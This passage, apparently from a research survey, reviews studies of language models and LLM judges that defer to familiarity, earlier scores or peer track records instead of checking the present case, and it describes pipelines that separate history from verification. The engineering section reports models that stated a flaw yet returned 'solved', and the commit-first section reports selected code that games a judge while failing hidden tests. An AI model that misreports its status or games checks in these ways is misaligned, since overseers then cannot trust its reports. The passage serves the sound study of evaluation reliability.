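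The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The general argument still holds, but the differences are now 0, 2 and 2. The differences of 2 still rule out all purple and all yellow, but the difference of 0 between purple and yellow no longer rules out all maroon. The answer is yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. A model that recalls the famous proof can repeat nearly all of it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Recalculating the three differences from the numbers in the question is the only extra step needed to check.

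To test whether the models were just unable to solve the easy puzzles, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them in unfamiliar settings. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is the same, but the problem no longer looks like the famous one. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles, so familiarity caused at least part of the failure.

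Other collections of puzzles gave similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) introduced 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models of the time were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. Qwen2.5-7B, the best of five small open-weight models, solved at most half of the variants.

Models can also lose accuracy when a new wording hides a problem they know. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models solved most famous probability problems almost perfectly, but their performance fell by an average of more than 20% when the problems were disguised. The study also changed the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors, so that the contestant should keep the original door. Several models still recommended switching. The researchers left this problem out of the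 average because the change also made it harder.

### Where newer models have closed the gap

The models Fascendini and colleagues tested did not use extended reasoning, which may explain many of their mistakes. In May 2026, a homemade test, *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), gave 94 short prompts, some of them altered riddles, to two GPT models (5.4 and 5.5) and two Claude Opus models (4.7 and 4.8), all with reasoning. Every run scored 92 or 93. GPT-5.4 made one mistake, recommending walking to a car wash 100 metres away even though the car needed to be there. The riddles differed from those Fascendini and colleagues used, and many of the prompts were not altered riddles, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

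Reasoning helps more with some kinds of trick question than with others. In *BrainBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored highest on questions about social intent, at 80%. It scored lowest, at 47%, on questions that depend on a negation or an exception, where the much older GPT-4o mini scored 73%.

The clearest evidence on current models comes from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems for *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* and published the results in October. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had one changed value or assumption that made the situation impossible. The problems were not famous, so a model could not recall a stock answer, but the flawed version looked like an ordinary exercise. Models had to end each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that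 anything might be wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. The valid versions show whether a model rejects problems indiscriminately. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its rejections are not evidence that it checked the problems. The other 13 models rarely rejected a valid problem, and 275 of their 279 rejections of impossible ones named the actual flaw.

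Skill at solving problems didn't guarantee that a model would notice a flawed one. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. But GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7.

Some recent models noticed the flaw and still reported success. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down, and its left end should lift by 3.49 mm under the given loads. The impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 mm lower. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the remaining problem and answered "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

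Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 went on to answer a corrected problem. An engineer who reads the whole reply might find that helpful, but a program that reads only the status would wrongly treat the original problem as solvable.

### Copying the nearest worked example

Prompts often include a few solved cases, and some systems retrieve the past cases that most resemble the new one. A model that copies the verdict of the nearest case would approve the patch with the missing length check, because last week's nearly identical patch was sound. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because copying the nearest case and applying the rule usually give the same answer.

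Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which applying a rule and copying the closest example give different answers. The prompt defines endings for made-up words: "big" adds *-or*, "small" adds *-il*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud", which becomes *zud-or-um*, and asks for "big many wug". The rule gives *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the ending of the closest example will answer *wug-or-um*. The words and endings change in every prompt, so a model can't have memorised them.

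The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(correct answer)]

Of the 17 open-weight models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, which means they gave the copied answer more than twice the probability of the correct one. Eight had a P(copy) of 0.30 or less, and three were in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

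Deleting the closest example made the copied answer less probable, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect. The copied answer therefore came from the resemblance, not from the length of the prompt or a bias toward certain endings. The researchers also blocked the models from using particular words in the prompt when they answered. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending of the closest example changed the balance between the two answers about twice as much as blocking the word "many" in the question. In models that applied the rule, blocking "many" had several times more effect than blocking the ending.

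They then followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads), the question began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. But the model did better than chance at picking the correct word from four options only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the word itself only after about 3.6 trillion. A model can therefore stop depending on the closest example long before it can work out the right answer.

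In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of worked examples and updated the answers where necessary to keep every example correct. Some of these examples still lowered accuracy, so an operator who only checks that the labels are right could miss the problem.

The examples a model sees in training may also affect how much it copies. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained only with similar examples in their prompts remained more prone than models trained with random or contrasting examples to copy a label whether or not the example resembled the new case. The difference was less consistent on real data, where even the closest available examples are not always similar.

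None of the 17 models in the made-up-word experiment was a frontier model, so the results may not apply to current systems. Someone could test a current reviewing model by showing it an earlier patch with the verdict on that patch, then asking about two new patches, one with the length check and one without. If the model gives both new patches the earlier verdict, it has copied the example.

### Judges that favour text like their own

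The work under review may also resemble what the judge would have written. A judge can prefer its own answers without being biased. Its answers may be better, or it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) introduces a control for such mistakes. The control compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 55% of the time. Only the extra 5 percentage points are evidence of self-preference, and the rest reflects how hard the questions are.

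*Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for quality differently, using three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the standard. It found that both the style of a response and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training affected self-preference. This control depends on the three models' judgments, which may also be biased.

Judges can favour related models as well as themselves. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models from 2024. For each of 194 prompts, judges from every family compared the answers from each pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers, but each assessed answers from another model in its family. A family's support is the average share of the vote its answers received, with a tie counting as half.

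| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Each row compares different judges on the same family's answers, so the quality of the answers cancels out. Measuring how much a judge prefers its own family to the others would mix bias with quality. It would make the Qwen judge appear to have a bias of 16 points, largely because Qwen's answers were the best, and the Yi judge appear to have none, because Yi's were the worst. The corrected difference is the same for both judges.

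As a further control for quality, two annotators compared some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Adjusting for their preferences didn't reduce the effect. But the annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the comparisons, so this control could have missed real differences in quality.

Much of the preference may come from familiarity. The judges found text from their own family more predictable, on average assigning its tokens about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. After the other controls, being from the same family multiplied the odds of support by about 1.35. When Awuni and colleagues also controlled for predictability, the multiplier fell to about 1.12. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, but the drop is what one would expect if judges reward text that resembles what they would write.

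The order of the answers affected the judges' choices more than family did. When the researchers swapped the two answers, judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. The researchers counted each reversal as a tie, which removes the effect of order but may also hide some family preference.

Even a modest preference can change a ranking. The average difference of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard that uses an LLM judge. These results come from older models, so they don't show how strongly current frontier judges favour related models.

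## Prompts and pipelines that separate history from verification

People who build systems on an existing model can control what it sees and when, though they usually can't change how it weighs a name, an earlier score or a familiar-looking case. Their options range from adding a sentence that tells the model to ignore the history to building a pipeline that hides the history from the checking model and factors it in afterwards with a few lines of code.

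### Telling the model to ignore the history

In the experiment where judges saw a failing prior score, Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested two instructions on GPT-4.1, using only one text, the summary about relativity. One instruction told the model to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The other told it to assess each criterion separately, with evidence from the text, before scoring.

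| Instruction | Score without history | Score with a prior score | Shift | Effect of each extra point in the prior score | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 | |
| Disregard the history | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 6% |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 | 18% |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 stopped reacting to the size of the prior score, but including a prior score in the prompt still lowered its own score by almost half a point. An operator who looked only at the scores with history would see a rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and could easily conclude that the warning had worked, but the warning raised the scores without history by about as much.

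The warning worked better on the compliance labels. Without it, a false label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points on the samples the old classifier had got right. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the false label, although the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. GPT-4.1 still switched from a correct answer to the false label on 7 of 163 samples, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. On the samples the classifier had got wrong, even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% when it saw the classifier's label and 29.7% when it didn't. Step-by-step reasoning helped less than the warning, and a false label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

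To ignore a piece of information, a model has to work out what it would have answered without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and the researchers compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt left out race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the difference in log-odds averaged 3.85 with no instruction, 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing them. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those given when race and gender were left out.

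A similar instruction overcorrected when the models took sides in a dispute between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, but it favoured the other person when told not to be sycophantic.

An instruction can also remove useful judgement along with a bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied judges that favour answers with citations and source labels. When two answers differed only slightly in quality, GPT-5.5 chose the worse one 50.5% of the time if that answer displayed citations. Strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this rate to zero.

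The researchers then used pairs with a clearer difference. Both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a necessary step, and in 91 of 100 pairs both human annotators preferred the complete one. Under some of the stricter instructions, judges began to call these pairs ties. They still chose a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so a test that used only plain errors would not have shown that they had become worse at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

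Worked examples can help a judge that isn't checking the right thing. In the pilot for the document test, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 43 of 48 old documents that were still current on the date in question. After Shah and colleagues added two worked examples, one of which showed a judge passing a correct answer, the false alarms fell to 5.

### Describing the record's weakness

An operator can also leave the record in the prompt and say what is wrong with it. For the amendment record that was missing half its entries, Shah and colleagues either labeled its line an unverified note from an automated tagger or warned that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. The line itself still read "in force".

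The table shows how many faults each judge caught out of the 24 missing from the record, and how many of 48 correct answers it wrongly flagged because a newer document had updated, but not replaced, the one cited.

| | Texts alone | Official record | Unverified note | Record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: caught | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: wrongly flagged | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
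| GPT-5.5: caught | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5: wrongly flagged | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: caught | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: wrongly flagged | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B: caught | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 26B: wrongly flagged | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the first three judges, both descriptions restored most of the lost catches, but the false alarms also returned. For Claude, the gain in catches fell just short of statistical significance. Shah and colleagues suggest that these judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. They argue that a judge weighing both would have had no reason to flag more of the updated documents, since the record was correct for all of them.

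The judges still made some use of the record. It listed the other 24 faults, and all four judges caught every one under both descriptions, whereas they had caught between 18 and 23 from the texts alone. They relied on the record when it listed a replacement and discounted it when it listed none, which is sensible if its only defect is missing entries.

Correct weighing would also produce some of the returning false alarms, because an "in force" line from a half-complete record is too weak to outweigh good evidence from the texts. The prompts left out how much of the record was missing. A better test would use two versions of the prompt, one describing the record as 50% complete and the other as 95%. The judge would flag fewer documents in the second version if it weighs the evidence, and the same number in both if it simply switches to the texts.

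The warning adds only a sentence to the prompt, so its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose Gemini reviews a batch of answers in which 40 cite replaced documents that the record misses and 200 cite documents that have been updated but not replaced. At the rates in the table, the warning would catch 35 more faults and add 25 false alarms. If the record were complete, the warning would be untrue and could only do harm.

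### Checking each claim in a separate call

The model deepseek-chat had missed more vulnerabilities when the static-analysis notes falsely indicated a safety check. Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes to it, four on one set of functions and four on another. The table gives the change in the share of vulnerable functions that the model detected despite the false notes.

| Change to the prompt or pipeline | Set | Change (percentage points) |
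|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | First | +11 |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | First | +18 |
| Remove every assurance, true or false | First | None |
| Print the line of code that each note cites | First | None |
| Check each claim in a separate call and remove the refuted ones | Second | +6 |
| Check each claim in a separate call and show the refuted ones | Second | +13 |
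| Audit the code without notes, then reconsider with them | Second | +5 |
| Audit first, then reconsider with separately checked notes | Second | +6 |

Of the four methods Liu and Gao tested, rewording the assurances performed best, and the improvement was highly significant even after correcting for the number of methods. But on new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They had picked the best method and measured its improvement on the same functions, so part of that improvement was probably luck.

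Printing the cited line put the contradiction directly in front of the model, but the model still didn't use it.

For the final test, Liu and Gao chose the separate check that shows refuted claims. It works in two calls:

1. The model sees the function and a numbered list of the tool's claims. For each claim, it quotes the line of code that decides the matter and answers "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear".
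2. In a new call, the model audits the function. It sees the confirmed claims, the unclear ones marked as such, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

A single test, with the method and hypothesis fixed in advance, used 300 new pairs of functions. Deepseek-chat's detection rate with false assurances rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and its accuracy with true notes did not change. Qwen-plus's detection rate rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 percentage points with true notes, but both changes could be due to chance.

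The method doubles the number of calls, although the first call produces only a short list. Showing the refuted claims may work better than removing them because the list directs the auditor to the exact operation that lacks protection. Showing them might also just make the model more suspicious. Only vulnerable functions received false assurances, so the test doesn't show whether a refuted assurance would also lead the model to flag sound code.

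### Taking the history out of view

Kapetanovic and colleagues describe leaving out irrelevant metadata, where the workflow allows it, as the direct safeguard, because a judge can't defer to a score it hasn't been shown.

The history has to be absent from the whole conversation. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 a full case and then a version without race and gender, written as though the model had produced it, and told it to consider only the second. Its answers differed by 7.25 on average from those it gave when it had never seen race and gender, nearly twice the difference with no intervention. The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, whose answer can't depend on details that the prompt leaves out.

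Models were unreliable at using this tool, which lets them call a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called a copy in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. In a third of GPT-4.1's calls, a pronoun revealed the person's gender. It is safer for a program to make the call and do the redacting. To redact a patch, the program would have to remove the author's name and address, links to earlier work, and any comment such as "same fix as last week".

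The pipeline also needs to keep the model that saw everything from overriding the blind copy's answer. In the disputes, Christian and Mazor gave each model the verdict of a copy that didn't know which party was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not, so some of the bias returned. But both prompts and both answers remain on file, so an override is easy to find.

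Resemblance is harder to remove than a name because it is part of the work. Zhao and colleagues used a pipeline with two model calls. The first rewrites each answer in a common form that keeps the conclusion, the reasoning steps and any unsupported claims but drops the display of sources. The second compares the rewritten answers. This recovered between 96.5% and 100% of the preferences for the better answer, without the ties that strict instructions had caused. The same approach might reduce a judge's preference for text in its own style, although the rewriting model could introduce errors or remove a real difference between the answers.

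Removing information can make a judge less accurate. When Liu and Gao removed every assurance, detection fell by 10 points in cases where the assurances had been true. An operator should therefore distinguish between information about the source, such as its past success rate, and claims about the present case that the judge can check. A pipeline can hide information about the source from the judge and keep it for another part of the system to use later.

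### Committing to an answer first

In *commit-first judging*, the judge solves the task and writes down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, which it accepts only if the two match. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that this cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a Qwen3-4B judge from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout.

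Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method on code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of solutions to small Python tasks, and a program kept the best-scoring ones as the starting point for the next batch. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, measured correctness. On two of the four tasks, Sonnet wrote correct code from the start. For the other two tasks, the table gives the number of solutions, out of 96 in each of two runs, that scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

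| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge | Times Opus solved the task itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 of 3 |

In the interval task, a typical faulty solution merged (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4), although the two don't touch. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The commit-first judge had a correct solution to compare with, so it did not make this mistake.

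In the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input it should have rejected. The selection process then favoured solutions with the same mistake. In one run, the final solutions passed 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's own solution, while their average score was 0.99.

Gozel recommends having the judge solve some tasks beforehand and scoring its solutions with tests it can't see. This cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku solved the interval task three times out of three, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 solutions, so the more expensive model isn't always the better judge. But the test is crude, with only three attempts per task. Opus solved the interval task only once, so the method's success there may have been partly luck, and in another run Opus could have committed to a wrong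 solution.

The method is not yet standard. Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found that none used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem step by step when it could already see the candidate answer. The Qwen judge had worked the same way when it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

The same order can protect a check from a track record if the judge reviews the patch and the system saves the verdict before anyone looks up the author. One training method does the reverse and has a model summarise its peers' history first. Saving the verdict matters. When Liu and Gao had a model audit the code first and then reconsider with the notes, it gained only 5 points against false assurances, perhaps because it could still revise its verdict. Committing to a verdict first also requires a task with a definite answer. A patch can be correct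 in many ways, so a reviewer might instead commit to a list of tests that any correct patch should pass.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

Hiding the record doesn't help if the prompt contains too little to judge the case. You and colleagues survey judges that can obtain the missing evidence. They describe the process as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

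Here sₜ is what the judge has established so far. Its policy π selects the next action, aₜ, such as running a test or opening a file, and the result, oₜ, updates sₜ. After T steps, the judge gives its verdict, ŷ. For a patch, the judge might run the existing tests, find that none of them covers the changed line, and then write and run one that does.

The checks can be fixed in advance or depend on earlier results. The survey counts a system as this kind of judge only if at least one step obtains evidence, verifies something specific, or reconsiders a judgement in light of another check, and the result affects the verdict. A system does not qualify if it only assigns different roles to five copies of a model, has each give an overall score, and takes a vote.

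You et al. compared five of these judges with ordinary ones on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks may understate the benefit for code because they mostly test which of two responses people prefer, and a judge can often decide that from the text alone. Cost and reliability remain open problems because each step adds a model or tool call, and tools can return wrong results, which agents often accept.

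A judge with tools could also look up the contributor. For an independent check, the judge should have access to the code and tests but not to the contributor's profile or earlier reviews.

### A worked pipeline

The following pipeline uses a track record and a check without letting one influence the other:

1. A program removes the source's name, past scores and earlier verdicts from the item.
2. A model examines the item in a new conversation, using tests where possible, and either flags it or clears it. The program saves the verdict.
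3. The program looks up the source's record.
4. Code combines the two.

Suppose 18 of the source's last 20 results were sound and 2 were faulty. The beta formula for reputation, applied to faults, gives a fault probability of (2 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 3/22, or about 14%, so the odds of a fault are 3 to 19.

In tests on items with known faults, the check flagged 80% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/10, or 8, and raises the odds of a fault to 24 to 19, a probability of 56%. A clearance has a ratio of 20/90, or 2/9, and lowers the odds to 2 to 57, a probability of 3.4%.

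Expressed as counts, the same figures mean that of 2,200 items from sources like this one, 300 are faulty and 1,900 are sound. The check flags 240 of the faulty items and 190 of the sound ones, so 240 of its 430 flags are correct. It clears the other 60 faulty items and 1,710 sound ones, so 60 of the 1,770 cleared items are faulty.

The right response to the result depends on the costs. If releasing a faulty item costs $1,000 and holding back a sound one costs $100, the program should hold back any item with a fault probability above 1/11, or about 9%. It would have to hold back everything from this source if it used the record alone, but with the check it can release four items in five.

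The answer is only as accurate as the check's measured error rates. If the check actually flags 20% of sound items, the likelihood ratio of a flag is 4 and the probability after a flag is 39%, not 56%. The record also has to come from confirmed outcomes. If the program counted every cleared item as a success, the 60 faults that the check missed would improve the source's record.

Code is better than a language model for the last step because the calculation is short and models sometimes get it wrong. The form of the request can also affect accuracy a lot. Jhang found that a brief breakdown of the arithmetic almost eliminated errors on probability problems, whereas asking for a weight with each of several estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

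### Counting the same record twice

The calculation fails if the checker has already seen the record. Suppose the checker knows about the 18 sound results, combines them perfectly with what it finds in the item, and reports a 56% chance of a fault. The program takes this as a fresh finding and applies the record again:

24/19 × 3/19 = 72/361

Using the good record twice lowers the calculated probability of a fault to 17%, so the item seems likely to be sound even though it is more likely than not to be faulty.

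A checker that skips the item causes a different error. It repeats the record's 14%, so the program counts the same record twice and gets odds of 9 to 361, or 2.4%. The system becomes much more confident that the item is sound, even though the item was never checked.

Hiding the record from the checker prevents both errors. If the checker has to see the record, the program can treat the checker's probability as final, provided it is well calibrated, and leave the record out of its own calculation. It can also measure the checker's hit and false-alarm rates separately for each kind of record and use the rates that apply. If a reviewer is more lenient with trusted contributors, approval of a trusted contributor's patch then counts as weaker evidence that the patch is good.

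Another idea is to tell the model that combines the reports to count each source only once. In the November 2026 study of evidence fusion, Shao and colleagues found that this instruction can help or harm, depending on the model and on how closely the reports depend on one another. Counting a source once is exactly right only if its reports are copies. At the two intermediate levels of dependence they tested, three agreeing reports were worth 1.702 and 1.274 independent ones.

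Claude Haiku 5.5 tends to count repeated evidence too heavily, so the instruction should help it. It did when the reports were copies, reducing the model's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3, but it increased the error from about 12 points to 21 when the reports were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were already almost exact, so they had nothing to gain from the instruction.

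GPT-6 Luna's results show why following the instruction is a poor measure of success. With independent reports, counting each source once would have changed the answer from the stated prior in 415 cases. Luna gave the answer the instruction called for in only one. Its typical error still fell slightly, from about 28 points to 25, because the instruction made it rely a little less on the prior.

A gentler note explained, without numbers, that a copy adds nothing and that the value of separate reports from one source depends on how they arose. It hardly reduced any of the four models' accuracy, but it also helped little. With copied reports, Haiku's typical error fell only from about 18 points to 17.

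The models in the main experiment were given the exact degree of dependence between the reports, which is seldom available in a real system. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus gave three partly dependent reports the weight of 1.857 independent ones instead of 1.702. That error is small, but the description was accurate, and a system can produce an accurate description only if it logs what each agent had read before giving its verdict. In the conference experiment by Xie and colleagues, the second agent had read the first one's recommendation and almost always agreed with it. A program that stored only the two verdicts could not detect that the second was probably worth very little.

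## Training models to use history without skipping the check

Training can change a model's habits, whereas prompts and pipelines work around them. The aim is a model that learns from a source's record when it can't check a case and overrides that record when a check contradicts it.

Training a model to use history can conflict with training it to check each case, because training usually rewards a correct verdict however the model reached it. A model that approves all of the trusted contributor's patches is right 95% of the time. A model that follows the ordinary check, which misjudges 10% of faulty patches and 10% of sound ones, is right only 90% of the time, so it gets less reward than the model that skips the check.

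A developer could add faulty patches until they made up half of this contributor's training examples. The model would then score better by checking, but the record would no longer predict anything, so the model would learn to ignore it. A larger penalty for missed faults also rewards checking, and it keeps the record predictive. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a missed fault, following the check has an average penalty of 0.19 per patch, compared with 0.95 for approving everything.

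### Epistemic Context Learning

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method for teaching a model which other agents, or peers, to trust. The researchers first tested ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They used two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. Each model saw five earlier questions and then a new one, all with answers from the same two peers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The model earned a reward only for a correct final answer.

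After training, the researchers changed the peers' behaviour on the new question. In one test the peers swapped roles, so the one with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. In another, both were wrong. The table shows Qwen's accuracy.

| Task and what the peers supplied | Usual roles | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
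| Maths, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Programming, answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Programming, answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

A model that relied on the history would have followed the wrong peer after the swap. Qwen's accuracy barely changed, so it was mostly judging the current answers. (Every maths score is a multiple of 1/37, so the test probably had 37 problems, and the fall from 73.0% to 62.2% was probably a difference of four problems.) Llama's results were similar.

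The collapse when both peers were wrong is more worrying. A version of Qwen trained without peers solved 64.9% of the maths problems, so the model in the table must have missed many problems it could have solved. The training data can explain this, because one of the two peers was always right and the model only ever needed to choose between them.

The new method splits the task into two stages:

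1. The model sees only the history and writes a profile of how reliable each peer has been. It can't see the new question or the peers' answers to it, so it can't judge the peers by how convincing they sound now.
2. The model sees the profile, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history, and gives its final answer.

In the first stage, the model earns a reward of 1 for naming the most reliable peer and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns a reward for a correct answer. On maths problems with answers only, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 73.0% with one stage, 75.7% with two stages and a single reward, and 81.1% with two stages and both rewards. Adding the reward for naming the peer to the one-stage version lowered its score to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

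The history doesn't mark which earlier answers were right, so the model has to check them itself to build the profile. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the frontier models tested named the reliable peer at least 85% of the time. The small Qwen 3 models did so 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that can't check a hard question may also be unable to grade earlier ones like it, which limits the method where a record would be most useful.

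### When the trusted peer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues used four peers in their main experiments. They trained Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, and prompted larger models to work in two stages without training them. In the adversarial version, one peer always gave the right answer and the other three always gave wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

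| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Two stages | Two stages, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Every model did better with the history, but once the peers swapped roles, every model did worse than it would have done alone. Gemini 3 Flash lost 31 points here, 50 points when it wrote a free-form profile instead of naming one peer, and 62.5 points on GPQA (from 97.5% to 35.0%). It could answer 90% of the GPQA questions alone, so it was abandoning answers it could have worked out.

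The drop does prove, as the researchers say, that the models now use the history. Some of the drop is reasonable, since a peer with a perfect record deserves trust on a question the model can't answer. But the method got models to use the history largely by getting them to check the case less.

Whether using the history is worthwhile depends on how often the record holds. By using the history instead of ignoring it, Gemini 3 Flash gained 13.4 points when the reliable peer stayed reliable and lost 17.7 when the peers swapped roles. The history therefore helps if the record holds on more than about 57% of questions. On GPQA, the same calculation gives a threshold of 84%.

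GPT-5-mini lost the least after the swap, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that it does more of its own checking. But it also gained the least from the history, so it may simply have given the profile less weight.

The test sets were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so one GPQA question is worth 2.5 points. A peer that is never wrong is also an unusually good guide. In a more natural version with four real models of different strengths as peers, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Gemini 3 Flash's GPQA score fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, or by three questions. The strong peer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, so the model had little to learn from it.

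Training also contributed less than the two-stage prompt for one of the two trained models. In the adversarial version, Qwen 3-4B scored 84.4% on MMLU-Pro with the two-stage prompt before training and 82.2% after it. Training did help Qwen 3-8B, whose score rose from 70.0% to 83.3%.

The prompted models became more independent when the researchers also showed them, in the second stage, their own reasoning about the question, produced without seeing the peers. When all the peers were wrong on GPQA, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 45.0% to 65.0%, and neither model lost accuracy in ordinary conditions. Both still did much worse than they would have alone.

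### Training on questions with other players' answers

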